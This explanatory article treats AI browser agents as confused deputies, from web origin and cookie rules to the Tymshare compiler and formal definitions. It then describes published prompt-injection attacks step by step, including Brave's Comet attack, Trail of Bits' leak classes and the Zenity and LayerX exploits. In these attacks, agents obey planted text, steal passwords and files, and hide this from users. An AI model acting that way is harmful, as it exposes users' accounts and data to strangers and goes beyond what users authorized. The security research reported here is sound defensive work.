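# AI agents as confused deputies: how they undo the separation between sites, accounts and tenants

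## How browsers, operating systems and clouds keep data apart

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by repeatedly reading content and taking actions with tools. A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, types and moves between pages, usually in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, a bank and an employer's documents. A browser with such an agent built in or added as an extension is an agentic browser. Other agents work with the files and programs on a desktop computer, or inside a company's cloud services.

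AI agents run on browsers, operating systems and cloud services whose designers spent decades keeping data apart. A page from one website generally cannot read a page from another. An app on a phone cannot open another app's private files. A company that uses a shared cloud service cannot see another customer's records. An agent with access on both sides of such a boundary can carry data or actions across it, sometimes because it followed instructions in text written by a stranger. Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own authority on someone else's instructions.

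### The web

Browsers separate websites by origin. The origin of a page consists of three parts of its address: the scheme (`http` or `https`), the host name (such as `www.example.com`) and the port, a number that browsers fill in themselves when the address leaves it out (80 for `http`, 443 for `https`). Two pages share an origin only if all three parts match. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, take the page `http://www.example.com/dir/page.html` and compare four others with it:

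| Other page | Same origin? | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| `http://www.example.com/dir/page2.html` | Yes | Only the path, which does not count |
| `https://www.example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Scheme, and with it the port |
| `http://example.com/dir/page.html` | No | Host name |
| `http://www.example.com:8080/dir/page.html` | No | Port |

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains why an origin includes both the scheme and the full host name. If `http` and `https` pages shared an origin, someone who controls the network could alter an unencrypted page and use it to access the encrypted one. The full host name matters because one organization may run services that should not trust each other. For example, a university may let students publish pages on its main host while it keeps grades on another. The origin is too coarse to separate the students'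 own pages, which share one host and therefore one origin, even if the students don't trust one another.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a script, a small program that a page brings with it and the browser runs, from reading data from another origin. The browser labels each script with the origin of the page it runs in, and labels each page's data with that page's origin. When a script asks for another page's data, the browser grants access only if the two labels match. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a user who has a hostile site open in one tab and a bank in another. The hostile site can neither read nor change the bank's page. The details vary between browser features, and W3C, which sets many web standards, says on its page *Same Origin Policy* that there is no single policy. It does identify one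 aim, which is that people should be able to visit sites they don't trust without harm to their sessions on sites they do.

The same-origin policy has always allowed a lot of communication between origins. A page may show images and run scripts from other origins. It may also send information to another origin, as when a user follows a link or submits a form. Barth points out that a browser that blocked all such requests would break hyperlinks. A site can also choose to let other origins that it names read its data. The policy doesn't stop a person from copying text from one tab and pasting it into another, either. Wang and colleagues consider this outside the policy's scope because the person knows about the transfer and has authorized it. The policy concerns transfers that software makes without the user's explicit involvement.

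A signed-in tab is worth attacking because the browser holds a cookie that the server accepts in place of the user's password. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) describes how the server sends the browser this short string and the browser returns it with later requests to the same server. After a user signs in, the string is commonly a session identifier, a random value that the server uses to look up whose session it is.

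For a long time, browsers attached a site's cookies to every request sent to that site, even if a page on another site had triggered the request. A hostile page could make a visitor's browser submit a form to the visitor's bank with the visitor's session attached. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. *Cookies* (Bingler, 2026), the draft revision of the cookie standard, describes a setting called SameSite that a server can use to limit it. In strict mode, the browser withholds the cookie from requests that start at another site, even when the user clicks a link. An employee who follows a link from webmail to an internal project page may then get a "not found" error. In lax mode, the browser sends the cookie when the user follows an ordinary link, but withholds it when another site submits a form that would change something.

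These settings depend on where a request starts, not on who decided to make it. When the bank's own page, in its own tab, submits a form, the browser attaches the same cookie whether a person or a program pressed the button, so the bank's server can't use the cookie to distinguish the two.

A page can also contain another page, called an embedded frame or iframe. Web developers use iframes for advertisements, videos and payment forms. The user sees one screen, but if the two pages come from different origins, the browser applies the same-origin policy and neither page can read the other without the other's permission.

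Site isolation is a second line of defense behind that rule. Older browsers often loaded pages from several sites into one operating-system process (a running program with its own memory) and relied on checks inside that process to keep the sites apart. In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) counted 94 reports from 2014 to 2018 of bugs in Google's Chrome that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy. Then came Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors execute instructions before knowing whether they are needed. These attacks let a script read the memory of its own process even if the browser had no bugs.

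Chrome gives every site its own process, even when the site is embedded in a frame on another site's page. A filter keeps most of other sites' web pages and data files out of that process, and the browser's privileged main process checks each request for data against the site that the requesting process belongs to. The change took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code, and it increases memory use by roughly 9 to 13%. Chrome received two reports of ways around the same-origin policy in the six months after the 2018 launch, down from nine in the six months before. The drop is encouraging, though the counts are small and cover a short period. The new design stopped both attacks reported after launch.

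In this design, the process that draws a page never receives the image of an embedded frame from another site. A separate process combines the images for the screen, because a hostile page with access to the combined image might read private text from it. A browser agent that works from screenshots receives that combined image.

Site isolation is coarser than the same-origin policy, and it is not available everywhere. A site is the scheme plus the registered domain, so `https://foo.example.com:8080` belongs to the site `https://example.com`, according to *Site Isolation* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome. This broader grouping keeps older pages working when they rely on communication between subdomains. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, desktop Chrome isolates all sites. Chrome on Android phones with enough memory isolates mainly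 sites where users sign in, and Chrome on iPhones isolates none because it runs on WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari. WebKit's *Site Isolation* describes the feature as under construction in January 2025, with engineers still fixing functions it had broken.

### Operating systems

Site isolation relies on the operating system, which stops one process from reading another's memory. Desktop systems such as Windows, macOS and Linux grew out of a design that protects files by user account. Each file has an owner and a list of who may read or change it, and when a program tries to open the file, the system checks which user the program is running for. Traditionally, it did not also check which program was making the request. Under this design, a game that Alice starts can open her tax return, her photographs and the file where another program keeps her passwords. The design protects Alice from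 Bob, who has an account on the same machine, but does little to protect her from a program she has started herself.

Android and iOS treat each app as something close to a separate user. Each app has a private store of files that other apps cannot open, and it needs the user's permission to read the contacts, get the location or turn on the camera. Newer desktop systems have added some of the same limits. On a Mac, an application needs the user's permission to read the documents folder, record the screen or control other applications.

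Desktop operating systems apply per-application limits unevenly, though. Programs that a user starts from a command line, including many coding agents, still commonly run with most or all of that user's permissions. An agent that operates a whole desktop also needs broad permissions to see the screen and move the pointer. Once the user grants both, the agent can see and operate whatever other applications display. The per-application limits still apply to every other program on the machine.

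### Clouds

In a cloud service, thousands of customers may share the provider's servers and databases. Each customer organization whose data the provider must keep separate is called a tenant. The provider often separates tenants in software, by labeling each record with its tenant and checking that whoever makes a request belongs to that tenant. Within a tenant, each employee has an account whose permissions determine which mailboxes, folders and customer records the employee can open. A program can therefore keep tenants' data separate but still show an employee data that their account has no permission to open.

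Programs usually prove their right to cloud data with an access token, a string that the service issues and the program sends with each request. The token stands for an account and a set of permissions, and it normally expires. Anyone who holds the common kind of token can use it, much like a session cookie.

OAuth is the common standard for issuing such tokens to outside applications. Suppose a scheduling application needs to read a user's calendar, which another company hosts. The application sends the user to the calendar service, where the user signs in and sees a list of the permissions requested, such as reading events but not deleting them. If the user agrees, the service issues a token with those limits, and the application never receives the password. The user has approved a kind of access for that application rather than each request, and the token alone doesn't show the service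 why the application is requesting a given event.

### What an agent does with all this

A browser agent works in a cycle. It observes a page as text, a screenshot or both, and its language model chooses a next step, such as clicking or typing. The browser carries out that step, and the agent observes the result. The model bases each choice on its context, which is all the text and images the application has put there, including the user's request, the pages so far and the model's own earlier steps. Wang and colleagues call the running record the interaction history, and they stress that data from one page can stay available to the agent after it has moved on to another.

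Even a harmless task can bring data from two sites into the same model context. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues describe a user of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, with a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another. The user asks the agent to email a summary of the article. The agent reads the article and sends its text to a language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The model writes the summary. The agent then switches to the Gmail tab, finds the button for a new message, types the summary and sends it, all in the user's signed-in session. To find the button, the agent has to look at the Gmail page, so if the inbox is showing, the senders and subject lines enter the context too.

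Text from the two origins ends up together without any check having failed. The news site's script never read Gmail, and the two pages may have stayed in separate processes throughout. The text moved through the agent, which Lee and colleagues find in a part of the browser with more privileges than any web page. In the two agentic browsers and seven extensions they examined, the component that talks to the language model runs apart from the processes that display pages, and exchanges messages with them to receive page content and send actions. Ordinary browser extensions rarely worked across sites, but agents normally do so to complete a task.

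The summary seems to be a permitted transfer, like copy and paste, because the user asked for it. That request covers only sending one piece of text to one recipient, not sharing anything else in the agent's context. When a person copies a paragraph from an email by hand, the rest of the inbox is not copied with it.

Agents outside the browser gather data in the same way. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a list of tools, such as one that searches a mailbox, with a description of each. The application gives the model this list, passes the model's calls to the server, and puts the results into the model's context. One application can connect to many servers. It may hold a separate OAuth token for each service behind them, but the data fetched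 with those tokens can end up in the same context.

This matters more because the model may follow instructions from people other than its user. Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the content it reads as an instruction. The article in the example might contain an instruction meant for any agent that reads it. The model receives both the user's request and the article as text through the same channel, and it has no dependable way to tell which to obey. If it follows the article, it does so with access to the user's Gmail session. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who tested seven agentic browsers early in 2026, conclude that where an agent can read across origins, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

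All three kinds of boundary assume that software acting for one party does not take instructions from another. A browser can give a script the full authority of its page because the site's owner chose to put the script there. An operating system can let a word processor open every letter in a user's folder because the word processor does not follow instructions in the letters. The calendar service can accept the scheduling application's token because the text of an invitation does not determine what the application does next.

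The assumption has failed before. It failed in the compiler that led the programmer Norm Hardy to coin the term "confused deputy" in 1988. It also fails in cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a script into someone else's page and, as Barth notes, the script runs with that page's authority. Engineers could treat these failures as bugs and fix them by finding and closing the point where data had turned into commands. An agent is harder to fix this way because its job is to read text and act on what it means.

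## The confused deputy: authority from one party, instructions from another

### The compiler and the billing file

The compiler ran in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because some inessential details differ from what happened.

Tymshare kept the Fortran compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to `(SYSX)STAT`, a file in the same directory as the compiler. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory where it was stored. That directory also held `(SYSX)BILL`, the company's billing information.

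1. A user learned the name `(SYSX)BILL` and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing, as it would have done with any other name.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a license for SYSX and opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing information, which was lost.

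Every check worked as its designers intended. Users had permission to run the compiler and to choose an output file, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. No check tested whether this user could have written to `(SYSX)BILL` without the compiler.

Hardy describes problems with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could block only `(SYSX)BILL`, but that would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to change the compiler whenever someone added another. The output code was correct until Tymshare added the license, and to notice the problem, someone would have had to examine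 every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. Users who ran it lent it their own rights, and the license gave it rights over SYSX. The programmers meant it to use the license for statistics and the user's rights for debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so it couldn't specify which authority to use. Tymshare added a way for a program to "switch hats", or choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request for `(SYSX)BILL` under the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access. The rules for opening a file had also been growing more complex all along, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "ands" and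 "ors".

### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output instead of a file name. The compiler would have to present one of the two for each write. A user with no right to write to `(SYSX)BILL` would have no capability for it and so could not give one to the compiler.

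Habitat Chronicles (2017), a programmers' blog, quotes Hardy's summary, "don't separate designation from authority", and remarks that the saying mainly helps people who already understand it. Designation is naming the resource to use, and authority is the right to use it. At Tymshare the designation came from the user, but the authority came from the license.

Most operating systems and cloud services instead keep an access control list for each resource, which records who may use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reject the common view that the two designs hold the same information in a different arrangement. On that view, in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, an access list is a column and a list of capabilities is a row. Under access lists, however, a program refers to a file by a name that anyone may know, and the system looks up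 the right to use it separately. A program can therefore receive the name of a file from someone who has no right to that file. A capability system can rule this out, because the reference to the file is also the permission. Capability systems also give each running program its own rights, whereas access lists usually assign rights by user account.

A tighter access list that let the compiler write to `(SYSX)STAT` and nothing else in SYSX would have protected Tymshare's billing file. Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem, and hints that the statistics file needs protection too. The compiler must be able to write to that file, so a user can still destroy it by naming it as the debugging output. Taking rights away from a program limits the damage, but a user can still misdirect the rights that remain.

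In *ACLs Don't* (HP Laboratories, 2009), Tyler Close argues that access lists cannot support correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass from one party to the next. At Tymshare, the user gave a file name to the compiler, which passed it to the operating system. The operating system could tell that the request came from the compiler, but the request did not record who had chosen the file, and more detailed access lists would not have supplied that information.

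In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, a mailing-list thread that Miller (2026) started, Alan Karp, who works on capabilities, writes that many colleagues in AI agent safety mistake a confused deputy for a program with a bug that better input checks or fewer privileges would fix. By his definition, a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else". This describes the danger well, but it also covers much harmless software. A print server, for example, uses its own access to the printer on a document that someone else has chosen, and this harms nobody. To separate the harmful cases, a definition must also specify what the other person had a right to do.

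### Request forgery on the web

Close's paper gives cross-site request forgery as an example of the same error. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008) explain how it works in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*. A hostile page contains a form addressed to an honest site, with the fields already filled in, and a script that submits the form when the page loads. The browser sends the user's cookie with the request, so the attack works without the attacker ever learning the cookie.

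Gmail had such a flaw in late 2007. According to Barth and colleagues, an attacker used it to add a filter to David Airey's account that forwarded all his email, and then used the email to take control of Airey's web domain. They add in a footnote that Airey later repudiated the incident, so there is better evidence for the flaw than for the theft.

A browser is in much the same position as the Tymshare compiler. In *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an essay on the Waterken site, Close points out that a browser works for its user, with the user's sessions, and also for the websites whose pages it displays. A request does not indicate whether the user or a page's author wanted it. Cookies are ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program does, without the request having to name it. Close makes the same diagnosis of clickjacking, in which a hostile page lays an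 invisible copy of another site's button over something harmless. The user means to click the harmless item, but the click lands on the hidden button the attacker chose.

The most popular defense against request forgery is a secret random value that the honest site puts in its forms and checks when a form comes back. A hostile page cannot read the value, so it cannot build a form the server will accept. Close's essay treats this secret as a step from ambient authority toward capabilities, because whoever sends the request must supply the permission explicitly.

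Request forgery usually changes something on the honest site. In a later exchange with Adam Barth, Close (2010) argued that attacks with the same structure can also expose private data, giving the example of a program that copies a file from one web address to another. If a stranger can influence both addresses, the program may copy a file the stranger could not read to a place where the stranger can read it.

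### A signed-in browser agent

A browser agent also copies data from one address to another and may follow instructions from strangers. In the earlier example, a user asked an agent to email a summary of a news article. If the agent follows an instruction in the article to do something else in Gmail, it uses the user's session, which the article's author does not have.

| | Tymshare's compiler | Request forgery | Browser agent |
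|---|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | The browser | The agent |
| Authority it holds | License to write in SYSX | The user's cookies | The user's signed-in sessions |
| Who chooses the target | The user who runs the compiler | The hostile page's author | The author of text the agent reads |
| How they indicate it | A file name | A web address and form fields | Ordinary language |
| Check that passes | The compiler may write in SYSX | The cookie is valid | The cookie is valid and the request comes from the site's own page |

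The last row shows why the web's defenses against request forgery don't carry over to agents. Those defenses depend on the hostile page being unable to read or operate the honest one, and an agent can do both. When the agent fills in Gmail's own form in Gmail's own tab, the browser attaches the cookie and the form already contains the secret value. Close's step toward capabilities works against a page that has to guess that value, but not against an agent that can open the form.

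The origin of a page also does not show who wrote the text on it. Close, in a message quoted by van Kesteren (2009), observed that a browser distinguishes interactions only by origin, which does not help when small programs by several authors run in one page. Webmail is an extreme case, because every message in an inbox comes from the same origin, though each may have a different author.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, gives three ways in which agents differ from the operating-system case. Agents choose actions by a probabilistic process that depends on the text they have read. Their authority may pass through a chain of users, companies, other agents and services. The hostile request reaches them inside a document, an email or a tool's output, whereas a traditional program would receive it as an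 explicit call.

They illustrate the differences with a hypothetical office agent. A user authorizes the agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The agent passes the task to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The second agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can verify the credential, but it cannot detect that the text of an email caused the payment. This is the same loss of information that Close describes, in a chain with two more parties.

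The probabilistic choice of actions seems to be the most important of these differences. Web pages already carried hostile requests in 2007, and authority passed through chains of services before language models existed. Tymshare's programmers knew which authority the compiler should use for each line that wrote a file. They only lacked a way to express it, so a command for switching hats could have worked, at least for that program. An agent has no corresponding line of code. Its next click may result from the user's request, the article, or both, and its developers cannot say in advance which. Even if the agent could choose an authority for each action, hostile text might influence that choice too.

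### Who counts as the requester

Two papers from 2026 formally define the confused deputy, but they differ on browser agents, depending on whom they treat as the requester.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, writes a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation on a resource, such as writing to the billing file. Priv(*p*) is the set of privileges that a party *p* holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

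1. *U* lacks the privilege: (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*).
2. *D* has it: (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*).
3. *U* sends *D* a request.
4. As a consequence of the request, *D* carries out *o* on *r*.

The Tymshare case meets all four conditions. The browser agent attack meets them if *U* is the article's author, who cannot send email from the user's account. The agent can, the author's text serves as the request, and the agent acts on it. The signed-in user, who gave the agent its task, is the more natural candidate for *U*, but the definition then misses the attack. Condition 1 fails because the user is entitled to send email from that account. Treating the author as *U* stretches the definition, because Gallo's parties are authenticated and the agent has usually never identified the author of a web page.

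Gallo also offers a refinement that works when the requester is the signed-in user. When people make a request, they bring only some of their privileges to it, and this smaller set is *C*₀. A deputy is confused when a request leads it to act on a target that the request designates, using a privilege outside *C*₀. Asking for a summary of a document doesn't authorize the deletion of files, even if the user has the right to delete them. The refinement also excludes two cases that involve no confusion. The compiler keeps statistics for its own operation, which doesn't depend on the user's rights. And a payment service may move money that its customer could not move directly, because the customer is entitled to cause the payment.

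It is then hard for a browser agent to work out *C*₀ from a sentence in ordinary language. "Email a summary of this article to Dana" includes sending email. If *C*₀ contains permission to send email in general, it also covers an injected instruction to send a different message, whereas permission to send one message to one person would exclude that instruction. Gallo also acknowledges that a manipulated program might treat an action caused by a request as one it initiated itself, and so escape the limits on the request. Whoever implements the model has to solve that problem.

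*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the requester in a confused deputy attack as the authenticated user. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent retrieves the figures with its own broader access. This is a real risk in workplaces, where an agent often has more access than the people it serves. This definition leaves out attacks on a browser agent whose access is exactly the user's. Siu, He and colleagues classify those as indirect prompt injection, which they say occurs when an agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

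The second half of that condition is useful when a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website, because the agent should then accept the stranger's instruction to bake at 350°F. But it also creates a gap. Siu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and a recipe page that tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to charge. They call this a security violation even though the purchase serves the task. Yet the purchase satisfies their overall formula for a secure action, which requires that the action serve the task (*A*) and also that, for each instruction behind it, either the instruction comes from an authenticated source (*S*) or the action serves the task. "*A* and (*S* or *A*)" is logically equivalent to *A*, so the source of the instruction never affects the result.

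The payment card case is close to Hardy's. The user wanted a purchase, just as the Tymshare user was entitled to debugging output, but a party with no right to the card chose which card the agent would charge. A test of whether the action serves the task can miss this, and Gallo's refinement catches it only if *C*₀ specifies the card.

### Where the analogy fails

Hardy's remedy is to use capabilities to limit what a deputy can access. An agent with capabilities only for one article and one outgoing message to Dana could not access the user's bank, whatever instructions the article contained. Surapani and colleagues write that the confused deputy problem cannot arise in a strict capability system, but they note that a capability for an entire email service would still grant too much access.

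Capabilities provably do not stop every such attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk offer what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from these attacks. They consider a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs alongside a deputy with greater rights. The program is safe if, for every memory location the attacker would like to change, the attacker cannot affect the final value or could have written that value directly.

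Capabilities prevent the Tymshare attack in this model, because the attacker cannot obtain a capability for the protected file and pass it to the deputy. They fail when the deputy already has the capability and the attacker influences only what the deputy writes. In the simplest example, the deputy copies a value from a location the attacker can change into one the attacker cannot change. The paper compares this to SQL injection, in which a visitor's input to a website changes a command that the site sends to its database. Capabilities prevent all attacks if the deputy starts with no access to anything the attacker wants to change, but Rajani and colleagues write that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

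Capabilities therefore solve the confused deputy problem under Karp's definition, in which the attacker must choose the target, but not under a wider one that includes harm done by influencing what the deputy writes to a target someone else chose. The wider definition seems more useful for agents, because what an agent writes depends so heavily on what it has read. The article's author could not make an agent with two narrow capabilities write to a different person, but could still influence what Dana receives.

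Rajani and colleagues study only unauthorized writing, so secrecy needs separate treatment. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a date in the inbox and post it on a public events page. The agent needs to read the inbox and write to the page, and the user has approved both. But once the inbox's contents are in the agent's context, neither capability determines which of them may appear in the public post. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes the general case as a sequence of individually permitted actions that together amount to a leak. A system that checks each action alone would allow them all.

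Information-flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from. Rajani and colleagues label each value with the least trusted party that could have influenced it, and stop the deputy from writing low-trust values to protected locations. Their most thorough version also tracks influence on which branch of a program runs, and it prevents every attack in their formal language. Similar labels can track secrecy. Applying this directly to an agent is difficult because any word in a model's context may affect its output. To be safe, the output must carry the label of the least trusted text in the context, so after reading one stranger's page the agent could no longer write to any protected location. Practical designs have to keep some data out of the context or make exceptions.

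Some leaks involve no attacker. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant learns one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another. Gallo's four conditions arguably fit, since the second user had no right to the figure and the assistant revealed it while answering that user's request. The refined definition does not fit, because the second user never asked for the budget. A single user's agent can also create sensitive information by combining sources. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an assistant uses a person's calendar, location, email and contacts to infer a relationship that no source disclosed on its own. If the assistant then mentions the relationship in a message the user asked it to write, no stranger has chosen a target or given an instruction.

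## Published attacks that moved data between sites through a browser agent

### A Reddit comment and a one-time password

In August 2025 the browser maker Brave published an attack on Comet, an agentic browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Brave was building an agent for its own browser and found the flaw while looking at rival products.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, describes an attack that began with a Reddit comment containing instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. When a user opened the discussion and pressed Comet's button for summarizing the page, the agent read the comment and followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and began a sign-in with it, so Perplexity emailed the user a one-time password. The agent then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed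 in, read the password, and posted it with the email address as a reply to the comment. The attacker could read the reply and take over the Perplexity account.

The attacker could post comments on Reddit but could not read the user's mailbox. The agent could, and the attacker chose every site it visited after Reddit. Summarizing one page requires no other site, so the user's request clearly did not authorize those visits, though it is often hard to say what a request authorizes. The one-time password gave no protection, because Perplexity uses it to check that whoever is signing in can read the mailbox, and the agent could.

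Comet sent part of the page to its language model without separating it from the user's request. Brave reported this to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged the report and released a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. A test on August 13 suggested the flaw was fixed, so Brave published its findings on August 20. Brave later added a note that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack.

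The demonstration proves that an attacker could reach a mailbox through a Reddit comment in the version of Comet that Brave tested. It doesn't show whether any criminal had used the attack, or how often it would succeed, since Brave doesn't say how many attempts it made. Most later disclosures have the same limits.

Brave soon found related flaws elsewhere. Its follow-up covered Comet again and added another agentic browser, Fellou, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes the follow-up's description of injection as "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers. The security company LayerX found that an attacker could also put instructions for Comet into a link's address. Such a link could expose data from the email and calendar services a user had connected, according to a report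 quoted in Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*. OpenAI built several of Brave's recommendations into its own agentic browser, ChatGPT Atlas, according to Kaul Sahib's *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*.

### How separate weaknesses combine into a leak

In January 2026 the security consultancy Trail of Bits published a more general account, based on its assessments of several agentic browsers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

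- The chat context is the part of the agent on the user's computer, including the conversation history and the loop that runs the tools.
- Third-party servers are mainly the computers that run the language model. Data sent there leaves the user's control.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user deals with, each of which is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages and documents that an attacker controls.

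Every tool the agent has moves data from one zone to another. Trail of Bits sorts the dangerous movements into four classes:

| Class | Movement of data | Tools that can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network to chat context | Fetching a web page, attaching a PDF |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Browsing origin to chat context | Reading a signed-in account or the browsing history |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Chat context to browsing origin | Signing the user in to a site, adding to the browsing history |
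| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Chat context to external network | Anything that can send a web request |

A cross-site leak combines three of the four. First, the agent reads a document containing an attacker's instructions (INJECTION). It then loads a page from a service where the user has an account. The browser attaches the user's cookies, as it would if the user had loaded the page, and private data from the page enters the chat context (CTX_IN). Finally, the agent writes the data into a web address and opens that address, and the attacker observes the request (CTX_OUT).

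Blocking any one of these steps would stop the leak, but each is also something people want from an agent. An agent that browses the web has to read what strangers write. People use a signed-in agent because it can see their accounts, and it can do little online without sending requests. Limiting requests to a list of approved sites did not stop the leak, because the testers got data out through sites that the browser permitted, including a search engine.

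Smaller attacks need fewer classes. With INJECTION alone, the testers made an agent falsely tell its user that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaked the conversation. INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. The same pair could fill a user's browsing history with illegal sites. In another test, the agent searched the web for nearby restaurants and worked out the user's city from the results, which the search engine had tailored to them. That leak used all three classes of the cross-site attack, although the agent never opened a private account page.

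Trail of Bits compares these attacks to older web attacks. It likens false information from a planted document to reflected cross-site scripting, in which a malicious link carries a script that a website then runs in the visitor's browser. It likens an attack through Instagram to persistent cross-site scripting, in which the script stays on the site and affects anyone who views it. The attacker sent the user a direct message, and when the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages and sent them out. The firm considers the cross-site leak functionally identical to cross-site request forgery, because the instruction comes from one site and the agent uses the user's session on another.

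The comparison with request forgery understates the problem, because a page that forges a request normally cannot read the reply, but an agent can. Cross-site scripting is a closer comparison, but its remedy doesn't work here. Instagram can stop a message from running as a script by treating certain characters as plain text, but it can't neutralize an ordinary English sentence that way. The message and the contact list also share an origin, so a rule that only separates origins would let the agent read both and could only stop the data from leaving.

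The firm proposes such a rule, which would limit an agent's requests according to the origins of the content it has read. It also warns that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An injected instruction could therefore send the agent to a page that exploits a known bug and takes over the browser.

Trail of Bits does not name the products. It says this is because the flaws affect agentic browsers broadly and the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which finder and vendor agree on when to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot check which versions were vulnerable or whether the vendors have fixed them. The account is more useful for understanding how such attacks work than for judging any particular browser.

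### Invitations, emails and a fake game

Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, announced on March 3 that it had attacked Comet with a calendar invitation. When a user asked the agent to accept the meeting, instructions in the invitation led it to read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker, while still giving the user the expected answer. A second version used the 1Password extension, the user's unlocked password manager, to steal passwords or take over the whole account. Perplexity changed Comet before the announcement. 1Password replied that the cause was in Comet, not in its own product.

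According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, Perplexity blocked the agent's access to local files, and Zenity got around the block twice. Each fix closed the route Zenity had reported, but the agent would still follow a stranger's instructions. Brave also found the first Comet fix incomplete.

In June 2026 LayerX published an attack named BioShocking. The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked six agents to win. The last step sent each agent to a page that redirected to the user's work code repository on GitHub. LayerX reports that all six agents copied login credentials from the repository and gave them as their answer. The researchers had put the credentials there in a plain text file for the test.

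In this attack, the user asks the agent to play a game by the page's rules, and copying the credentials wins the game. A defense that only checked whether each action helped with the user's request might therefore allow the copying. However, the attacker would need to find users who ask an agent to play a game on an unfamiliar site, and such requests are probably rarer than requests for a summary.

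LayerX believes the game worked by convincing the agents that they were not in the real world, so that their safety training no longer applied. This is plausible, but the write-up doesn't describe giving the agents the same final step without the game, and some of them might have copied the file anyway.

Vendors responded differently to LayerX's reports of the flaw. LayerX lists OpenAI's Atlas as fixed. It says Perplexity closed or ignored the report on Comet, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark Browser and Sigma Browser never answered. Anthropic tried to patch its Chrome extension, Claude in Chrome, but the patch failed. LayerX had notified Anthropic in January 2026 and the others in October 2025. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) covered the attack on June 24, so every vendor had at least several months to respond before then.

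Zenity presented a wider set of attacks in August 2026 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Zenity describes these among others:

| Product | Where the attacker planted the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email | The agent sent out the user's Gmail, shared the whole Google Drive and helped take over Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A link under a social media post | The agent sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp, and in another test got an Amazon order shipped to the attacker |
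| ChatGPT Atlas | The browsing history | The agent gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository |
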